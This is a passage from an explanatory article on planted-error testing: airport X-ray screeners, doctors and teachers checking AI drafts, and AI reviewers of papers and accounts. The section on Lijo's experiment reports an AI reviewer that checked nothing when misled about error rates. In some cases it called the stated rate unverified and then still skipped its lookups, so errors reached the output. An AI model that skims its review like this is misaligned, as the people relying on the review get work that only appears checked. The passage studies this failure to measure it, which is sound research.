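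The formula assumes that every image tests the same ability and that luck on one image is independent of luck on the next. These assumptions might not hold for planted images, which vary in realism and appear over months in which a screener's skill can change. Buser and colleagues therefore estimated the reliability directly for various numbers of images, and their estimates closely matched the formula's predictions.

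### How many images a score needs

To find how much longer a test has to be, one can solve the formula for k:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

On average, it took 125 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 gives k = 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 3.86, and 125 × 3.86 is about 482. The published average is 481, and the small difference is due to rounding. Each half-year had its own requirement:

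| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

By the same formula, a score based on 20 planted images, the number Anna had in the first section, would have had a reliability of about 0.33 in the first half-year and 0.20 in the eighth.

Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images in half a year, but the number varied widely between screeners. The share who saw too few for a reliability of 0.8 rose from 25% in the first half-year to 82% in the eighth, when nobody saw the 728 needed for 0.9. This was partly because the required number of images had doubled and partly because more screeners were working part-time in other areas or on new machines that the study excluded.

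### Why the scores became less reliable

The average hit rate rose during the four years. It was below 90% in each of the first five half-years, when about 100 images were usually enough for a reliability of 0.7. As more screeners approached 100%, the differences between them shrank (a ceiling effect).

Suppose two screeners, Carla and David, each get 100 planted images. If the images are hard and their true hit rates are 75% and 85%, Carla will match or beat David's score by luck about one time in 20. If the images are easy and their true rates are 94% and 97%, she will do so about one time in five. Luck causes smaller swings when hit rates are near 100%, but the gap between the two screeners has shrunk even more. In Buser and colleagues' data, too, the error in the scores decreased over time, but the real differences between screeners decreased faster.

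A fall in reliability therefore doesn't mean that screening got worse. If every screener really detected 97% of threats, being unable to rank them by score would hardly matter, but it would be a problem if scores had risen because the test had become easier.

Familiarity with the images may be part of the reason. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. At that minimum rate, over half the original images could still have been in use after four years. A screener who saw 345 images every half-year would have seen 2,760 over four years, from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Each item had four images, so the screener would have seen the typical item about four or five times, in different bags. Screeners who remember a particular fictional gun may find it again without having become better at finding other guns.

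Experience, training and better recruitment could also have raised the average, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these causes. They still suggest that scores can be used to compare performance over time, which seems risky when nobody can tell how much of a four-year rise came from familiarity.

Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners probably had the same problem. They had practised with the same library for several weeks before the study began, and their scores were already very high and similar. Results were much better for 74 screeners of checked baggage. The correlation between even and odd days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 over 16 months. These screeners had a harder set of images, and their hit rates were lower and differed more from one another.

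Each item in the hold-baggage images also had a fixed place in a fictional bag, whereas items were placed at random in real cabin bags, which makes the difficulty vary much more. Hofer and Schwaninger could not tell whether random placement or the ceiling effect explained the poor results for cabin baggage. Random placement does not seem to rule out reliable scores, because the same kind of system reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 100 images in Buser's data, where the average hit rate was below 90%.

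Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a similar practice at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most airport screening in the United States. The TSA might remove images that nearly everyone caught, and it reassessed those that many people missed, in case they were unrealistically difficult. But changing the images can also lower scores even if the screeners haven't changed. Fox News (2015) reported that 501 of 830 officers at Orlando International Airport failed the test in one June. A TSA spokesman attributed this partly to new, less familiar images, along with inexperienced staff and schedule changes. He said scores improved in July.

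### Images that look fake

A seed can also be easy to catch because it looks planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 planted images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image. Based on the ratings, 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as an item at an odd angle or appearing to pass through another object. In 26%, the situation was unrealistic because no attacker would leave a weapon so easy to find. Some images had both problems, and 34% had at least one.

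Screeners at work probably recognise fewer than 34% of planted images as fake. The raters had an hour-long introduction to the possible flaws, took as long as they wanted and could press a button to outline the planted item. When first asked whether each image looked artificial in general, they rated only 14% as artificial. However, screeners may notice flaws that they can't describe, which the ratings would not capture. The sociologist Chiara Bassetti, who observed screeners at work for an earlier study, also found that they recognise some images because they look artificial.

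The average hit rate at this airport was 88%, and 34% of the images looked unrealistic. If screeners caught all of the unrealistic images, they would have caught about 82% of the rest (54 of every 66), and the unrealistic images would have raised the average by about six percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, since screeners presumably missed some of the unrealistic images too.

A worse problem would be screeners learning to look for flaws in the inserted images instead of weapons. Their scores would rise while their ability to find real weapons stayed the same or declined. Planted images alone can't reveal this, because screeners press the same button whether they spot a gun or a badly inserted picture of one.

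### Tests with real items

Buser and colleagues used covert tests to check whether scores on planted images predict the detection of real threats. The airport recruited people to take real prohibited items through security in their baggage without the screeners knowing. In the 1,184 tests analyzed, which involved about 470 screeners, screeners found the item 79% of the time, a lower hit rate than on planted images.

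Screeners who caught more planted images also did better on covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate was associated with roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing. If an average screener has a 79% chance of finding a real item, one who scores a standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation lower would have a chance of about 71%. The difference is large enough to matter at a checkpoint, but even the higher scorer would miss about one real item in seven.

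The comparison allowed for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the airport's difficulty rating for each test. Difficulty had a much larger effect than the screener's score. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of those for the easiest. The 79% success rate therefore depends on which tests the airport chose to run, and a different mix could have put it above or below the rate for planted images. The airport's staff also reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results. They may have been more likely to rate a test as hard if the screener had failed it, which would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

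A screener who stops more bags will catch more planted images and more real items, so the link between the two scores doesn't have to come from skill. Buser and colleagues could not correct for this because their system recorded only the total number of rejected bags. Many of those rejections were not false alarms, since the bags had broken the rules on liquids or electronics.

The data also came from a single airport. The researchers declare no competing interests, but Schwaninger and Sterchi are also affiliated with a Zurich research centre that has developed software for analysing planted-image data (CASRA, 2018).

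Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly examined whether a short tablet test could predict how well TSA officers perform at work. They also compared the officers' scores on planted images with covert tests. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff's team found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, and concluded that the validity of planted images remained unclear. Mitroff and colleagues disclosed with a 2017 poster that two members of the team co-owned a company that assesses screeners.

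This disagreement is unsurprising because the covert tests are unreliable. Buser's screeners took an average of only 2.5 tests each, far too few to measure any individual's performance. If each screener's result is mostly luck, it will correlate only weakly with any other score, even an accurate one. The large total number of tests in Buser's study partly makes up for this, so its finding deserves more weight than the lack of correlation in Mitroff's second dataset.

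Covert tests can also be too easy to pass. GAO reports that in 2015 TSA decided the results of one of its covert-testing programmes were unreliable, after separate tests by an independent contractor indicated that those results probably overstated how well officers performed. Buser's covert tests also came from the airport itself, so the true detection rate for real items could be below 79%.

The evidence supports using planted images to compare screeners who work at the same time and with the same image library, but not treating a score of 90% as a 90% chance of catching a real weapon.

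### Retraining after a low score

EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and at many airports they can resume screening only after passing a test on X-ray images. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

In the United States, TSA policy required each airport's security director to check scores every month and send officers below a target to remedial training. The target is secret. GAO doesn't give the number of images behind a monthly score, but the average of 345 per half-year at Buser's airport works out to about 58 a month. With that many images, reliability would average about 0.52, below the 0.8 that textbooks recommend for such decisions.

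If the target is 80%, a screener whose true hit rate is 85% would still fall below it by chance in about one month in seven, given 58 images a month. Each time, the screener would be sent to retraining. Averaging the scores over six months would make such mistakes much rarer, but it would take longer to notice a real decline in performance. An airport could instead give a second test after a low monthly score and decide on retraining only after that.

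Such a system also takes work to run. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of US airports sent no planted-image results to TSA's national database. Some airports had switched the function off for long periods because it did not work with new X-ray machines. At others, staff had to copy the results from older machines by hand and had not done so. GAO recommended that TSA collect the missing data and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

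### When the system reports no planted item

Immediate feedback has a side effect that test documents avoid. Screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may start to assume that every threat on the screen is fictional. If they press the button and the software reports that it planted nothing, whatever looked like a weapon is really in the bag, and someone needs to search it. Screeners who assume all threats are fictional may instead conclude that the bag is safe.

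A similar lapse could happen after a screener correctly spots a planted item and has to examine the same bag again. Because real threats are extremely rare, the screener could easily give the bag only a glance.

Buser and colleagues therefore argue that airports should keep running covert tests even where screeners score well on planted images. Frequent covert tests remind screeners that a threat on the screen can be real. They also cover parts of the job that planted images can't, such as searching a bag by hand after an alarm.

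## Doctors and teachers checking AI output with known errors

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and a doctor is supposed to correct it before it reaches the patient. Unlike an airport screener, who isn't told what is in a bag, the doctor starts with a finished answer, and sending it unchanged is quickest.

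### Four faulty replies out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of check in a simulation. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained known errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
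- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four drafts. At most seven caught any given error, and five caught the ketoacidosis error. The 95% interval for five out of 20 runs from 11% to 47%, so the experiment can't show whether that error was harder to catch than the others.

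Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for each one at least four physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been checked would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use. Someone who misses an error has no reason to trust the drafts less, so these answers are poor evidence of how reliable the drafts were. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention heavy workloads and how hard it is to think of another diagnosis after seeing a plausible one.

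The experiment was small, and its average depends heavily on the four errors chosen. No real patient was waiting for a reply, so the physicians may have been less careful than they are at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Doctors at work may therefore send fewer drafts unchanged than the physicians in the simulation. But that doesn't mean they catch more errors, because the physicians in the simulation often edited a draft without fixing its error.

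The experiment also had no comparison group with drafts written by people. The physicians might have missed the same four errors in a nurse's draft. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about 70% of the major errors in human-written papers, so missing two thirds does not by itself show that the physicians trusted AI too much.

### The same wrong score under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested the effect of an AI label on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

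Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given this score, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. The suggested score was always three points off. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair score was 2. The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

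| Version | Fair score | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh version, teachers ended further from the fair score when they thought an AI had given the 5. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% (0.30 points divided by 1.38) after adjusting for characteristics such as the teachers' subject, age and experience. Without the adjustment, the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

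Most of the remaining error occurred under either label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the score, their final marks were 1.38 points from the fair mark, although the list of right and wrong answers made that mark easy to work out. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Some teachers may have had reasons for giving a different mark, such as credit for effort, but these would apply under both labels.

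In the lenient version, teachers corrected the AI's score about as well as a colleague's, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two versions in a combined analysis.

Their explanation is that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and so let a strict AI score stand but are sceptical of a generous one. After the grading, they asked the teachers how able, fair and responsible the grader seemed. They calculate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%.

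Belief in the AI's ability is a doubtful explanation for why teachers deferred to it more, because the researchers also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so they may have rated the grader in a way that justified their choice. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

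The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology check AI more critically.

Because the list already showed which answers were right, the teachers hardly had to search for the error. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to overrule a score, whereas Biro's physicians first had to notice that something was wrong. An AI label might have a larger effect on a long document, where a reviewer who trusts the author can skip whole pages, but this experiment can't show that.

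An earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues did not find that labeling advice as AI-generated mattered. People had written all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever source they believed it came from. Together, the two experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice from any source, and that an AI label sometimes makes this slightly worse.

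### Wrong advice, correct advice and no advice

Several medical experiments keep the label the same and vary whether the AI's advice is correct. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

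The physicians with error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. The 76.1% covers three cases with sound recommendations and three with flawed ones. If the physicians with the flawed set also got 90.5% right on the sound cases, they got about 62% right on the flawed ones.

On that estimate, these physicians reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice in most cases, while Biro's physicians let most of the errors through. The difference may be due to the task. Physicians in the trial had to make a diagnosis and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so they had to think about the patient's illness whatever the AI had written. Biro's physicians had to review a reply, which they could do without making a diagnosis. The AI course may also have helped, but its effect can't be measured because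 every physician in the trial had taken it. Consulting the AI was also voluntary, so some physicians may have avoided the errors by never reading the recommendation.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice produced a much larger drop. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

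| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested them only on correct suggestions would have seen hardly any difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they were still wrong more often than right.

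Neither experiment shows how much harm the wrong advice did, because both compare it with correct advice rather than with no advice. Suppose doctors get 90% of cases right with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. If they would get 75% right alone, correct advice raises their score by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 13. But if they would get only 62% right alone, wrong advice does no harm, and the whole 28-point gap comes from the benefit of correct advice.

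*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports on 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. When they saw inaccurate AI predictions, they were significantly less accurate than clinicians without AI. They more often treated patients who didn't need treatment and more often failed to treat patients who did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy also fell below the baseline after incorrect AI advice.

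A doctor who would have reached the right answer alone may give it up after seeing a wrong one. By contrast, a journal reviewer who misses an error in a colleague's manuscript usually has no answer of their own to give up. A detection rate doesn't show whether a doctor made a mistake because of the draft or would have made it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need a group that answers the same messages without drafts.

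A system could hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. The 2025 experiment tested an ideal version of this remedy by withholding the inaccurate predictions from one group. Unnecessary treatment fell back to the level without AI, but clinicians still left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

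Professionals can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their study did not plant errors, so it can't provide a detection rate. But it shows that a general warning to trust AI less could make some reviewers worse, because they would also reject more correct advice, which can be measured only with clean controls.

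### Reacting to errors that people know about

People who learn that an AI makes mistakes might rely on it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States who were not selected for professional skill. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong, depending on their group. To keep them engaged, the researchers paid them to guess each time whether the tool would succeed, and then showed them a summary of the results.

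Next, the participants could bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times in ten should bid 0.9 × 50, or 45 cents, if they don't mind the risk.

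| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants who had seen more errors bid less, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. The bids were furthest below that value when the tool was most reliable. On this simple calculation, people relied too little on a good tool and about the right amount on a poor one. But they may have bid low for other reasons. They had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well, or they may have disliked the risk of losing money.

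Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to damage trust more than errors on hard ones, because they thought failing at something simple would make a tool look unpredictable. The bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

The experiment measures how people react to errors that someone has pointed out, not whether they can find them. Biro's physicians, unlike airport screeners, were not told when they missed an error. A draft with a missed error looked to them like another good answer, which may be why most still trusted the drafts at the end. At work, too, a doctor who sends a wrong reply may hear about it weeks later or never.

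A warning can also apply to a single recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a traffic light and numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. These ratings came from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

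As with the programmers who were told to look for security flaws, many of the physicians without warnings could probably have done better if something had directed their attention to the doubtful cases. But a red light also suggests which recommendation is wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians who saw warnings became better at checking on their own. If the other models miss an error and show a green light, the physician may check that case even less carefully.

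### Errors that AI drafts tend to contain

Experiments that change only the label can't show whether AI drafts are harder to check than human ones, because everyone reviews the same material. AI drafts may differ from human ones in style and in which errors they contain. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The teachers in Goulas's experiment saw only a number from the supposed AI, with no written explanation.

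Real AI drafts contain some errors that a human author would be unlikely to make. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products wrote from 142 consultations. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31% of the notes. Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who reviews a colleague's notes has little reason to check whether an examination took place, and may not think to check this in an AI's notes either.

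The 31% figure depends heavily on how the researchers counted. They used AI models to confirm suspected errors and had clinicians check samples of the results. Changing only the models' instructions moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9% to 79%. The lead author also works for a company that evaluates AI systems. Still, the notes contained kinds of errors that experimenters might not think to plant if they based them on human mistakes.

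*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written medical notes. It also points out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but that comparison is weak because there were only four faulty drafts. The conditions were also favourable, since the physicians could compare the reply with the symptoms in the patient's message. A doctor who signs an AI's note of a consultation has to remember what the patient said or go back to the recording.

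*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that omissions are even harder to find in legal work. A lawyer can look up a case cited in an AI-drafted brief and find that it doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out a decision that the court is bound to follow, the lawyer can find the gap only by doing the research the AI was supposed to do.

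## AI reviewers tested with planted errors

Language models now check documents as well as write them. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its human ones for 2026, and several companies sell AI reviews of scientific papers. Planted errors are a convenient way to test these systems. The *BMJ* trial needed about 600 volunteers and took most of a year, whereas Litvak paid at most 40 cents for a general-purpose model to review a paper. A model that starts afresh each time can also review a clean copy and three faulty copies of the same paper without remembering the others, while a person would soon notice what had changed.

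Language models can write the errors too. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models alter papers from a machine-learning conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. This produced 713 faulty versions, which would have been tedious to write by hand.

Errors planted automatically still need checking, because a reviewer that correctly ignores a harmless change is scored as having missed an error. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inspected 40 of their own machine-written errors and judged 33 to be real mistakes, five to be ambiguous and two not to be mistakes.

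### Best scores from 39% to 81%

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | One per copy, undermining a main claim | 39% |
| Litvak | Ten in psychology | Ten per paper, including deletions | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 from eight fields | Mathematical slips, false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experiments | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | Four per copy, from subtle to blatant | 71% |
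| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | Four per copy, from subtle to blatant | 81% |

The first row dates from 2025 and the others from 2026, but the tests also differed, so the rise from 39% doesn't measure how much AI reviewers improved in between. Xi and colleagues let each model name up to ten suspicious passages, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT 5, included the planted error 39.1% of the time. With only three passages, it scored 19.2%. Litvak set no such limit, and his best system, the later GPT-5.5, made about 51 comments per paper. Xi's team also filtered out trivial errors.

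Scores on Litvak's test depend on how hard he made the errors. His first set was so easy for models that he couldn't use it to compare them. He then wrote harder errors over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. The best score might well have been 80 if he had stopped a round earlier, or 60 if he had stopped a round later.

He also says he looked at a sample of the 100 errors but did not check all of them in detail. He used a language model to classify whether each comment matched a planted error, and he verified only a few of the results. He ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models have since succeeded several of them. He therefore advises against drawing conclusions from small differences between the systems' results.

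The best AI detection rates are far above the roughly 30% of errors that human referees caught in the *BMJ* trial, but none of the three 2026 tests measured how many of the same errors people would catch. Tests with planted errors also don't cover everything referees do. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of real conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues with the whole paper.

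Some low scores come from systems that keep their reviews short. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, came last in Litvak's test, where it caught 30 of 100 errors, and it caught 26.5% in Nguyen's. It reports only the few issues it ranks as most important. A short review can be useful and still score badly, as Greenhalgh objected about the *BMJ* experiment.

### Errors that every system missed

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Refine.ink, a paid reviewing service, caught the most errors that the best model missed, but it cost about $50 per paper. Nguyen's team saw a similar gain. The best of their six models caught 71.6% of the errors, and all six together caught 83.3%.

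These gains are smaller than they would be if the systems missed errors independently. Multiplying the miss rates of the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking gives about 0.00015, so if all errors were also equally hard, the chance that at least one of the 100 would escape every system would be under 2%. In fact, seven escaped every system. This is partly because some of the 11 are the same model with different settings, but the seven errors were also all of one kind, omissions.

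In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful referee would ask about this, but none of the systems did. A checklist of what a paper should contain might help by giving the systems something specific to look for.

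Because AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, a capture-recapture estimate based on their lists would probably be too low.

### Instructions and tools

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and varied both the model and its instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, Gemini's rate rose to 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed.

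The instructions also determined whether a system used its tools. Claude Code is a program that lets Claude open files, run calculations and download papers. With the one-sentence request, it read the papers and wrote its reports without running any calculations, and it caught 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, the same model and tools produced 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and caught 61.0%. The developers in Braz's study likewise found far more security flaws once someone had mentioned security.

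Some of the planted errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never downloaded the cited papers, although it could have, and it caught 27% of these errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia's team, has to fetch the cited papers and caught 47%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had memorized enough of that literature to spot many false citations without looking them up.

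Skepthical had the highest overall score in astrophysics, 70.6%, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.5 with the long instructions. But GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% with a shorter version of those instructions, and chance could explain the difference between that score and Skepthical's.

Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle one might change the second decimal of a number, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing caught less than 5% even of the blatant ones. Harder errors lowered the scores in this test, but the top system stayed the same and the rest of the ranking barely changed.

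### False alarms on clean copies

For most systems in Zubeldia's test, fewer than 10% of comments on the copies without planted errors were clearly wrong. But across the leading systems, 30% of comments on mathematics were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of comments on general issues.

Because these rates are shares of all comments, they can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 comments on the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 were wrong (9%). With the long instructions, it made 69, of which nine were wrong (13%).

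Skepthical had low false-alarm rates, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether comments on mathematics were right. If the module makes a mistake while reviewing, it could repeat that mistake while judging and count its own false alarm as correct.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on seeded papers, but they offered their best-scoring tool, OpenAIReview, to the public using a different model. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest.

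False alarms were a far bigger problem in a test on company accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) used the annual accounts of 43 large US companies and compared language models on 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 in which one number was wrong. In nine of the 14 completed runs, the model declared at least 95% of the clean accounts faulty, so its detection rate doesn't show whether it can tell faulty accounts from clean ones.

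The instructions may be partly responsible. They required the models to check whether certain items add up to a subtotal, but the accounts didn't show every item, so a correct subtotal could look wrong. Panda ran into the same problem with an ordinary program that checks fixed accounting rules. With 15 rules that always hold in the clean accounts, the program caught 53% of the planted errors and raised no false alarms. With 30 rules, some of which relied on incomplete figures, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

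One language model caught all 62 errors and flagged none of the 43 clean accounts, but with so few clean accounts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Its detection rate was also inflated, because some planted numbers had decimals that made them stand out, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted numbers to match the others, the detection rate fell to 79%.

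### How much an AI reviewer checks

Most of these tests can't show whether a system missed an error because it couldn't recognise it or because it never checked the passage. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguished these cases by recording every check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs that another model had drafted, each with nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

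Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs at each level. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. One random lookup would have exposed the error only 15% of the time, so the reviewer evidently had some sense of which figure looked suspicious. Each lookup after the first added only eight or nine percentage points on average. These rates are rough because there were only 25 briefs per level, and the 95% interval for the 32% rate runs from 17% to 52%.

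In the next experiment, the reviewer chose how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that reached the client as ten hours lost, and also stated how often the drafts were wrong. The table shows the expected time lost per brief when 5% of drafts contain an error, calculated from the detection rates in the first experiment.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
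|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 3 | 20.4 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 48% | 9 | 15.6 | 24.6 |
| 9 | 100% | 27 | 0 | 27.0 |

Across all the stated error rates, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews, although one well-chosen lookup would have been the best use of time. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it is better than checking nothing when the chance of losing ten hours (600 minutes) is above 27 in 600, or 4.5%. The reviewer's behavior changed at about that rate. When the stated rate was 2%, it skipped checking in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure.

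Lijo then falsely told the reviewer in its instructions that only 3% of drafts contained a wrong figure, when 12 of the 40 briefs did. The reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 wrong figures. When it knew the true rate, it caught all 12. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described that figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and it missed seven errors.

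In all 16 of these misses, the reviewer never opened a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it did open one, it corrected the figure. The 75% miss rate in the misled group therefore came entirely from not checking, and a more capable model that checked as little might have missed just as many. An employer who uses AI reviewers should record what they open as well as what they report. Unlike the radiologists in the eye-tracking studies, an AI reviewer that works through lookups leaves this record automatically.

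The experiment tested one model on one simple task, in which looking at the right line was enough to see the error. Reviewing a scientific argument is different because a system can read every sentence and still miss a flaw. The reviewer was also following explicit prices in its instructions. Lijo points out that the results are not direct evidence about people.

### Using an AI auditor to help people

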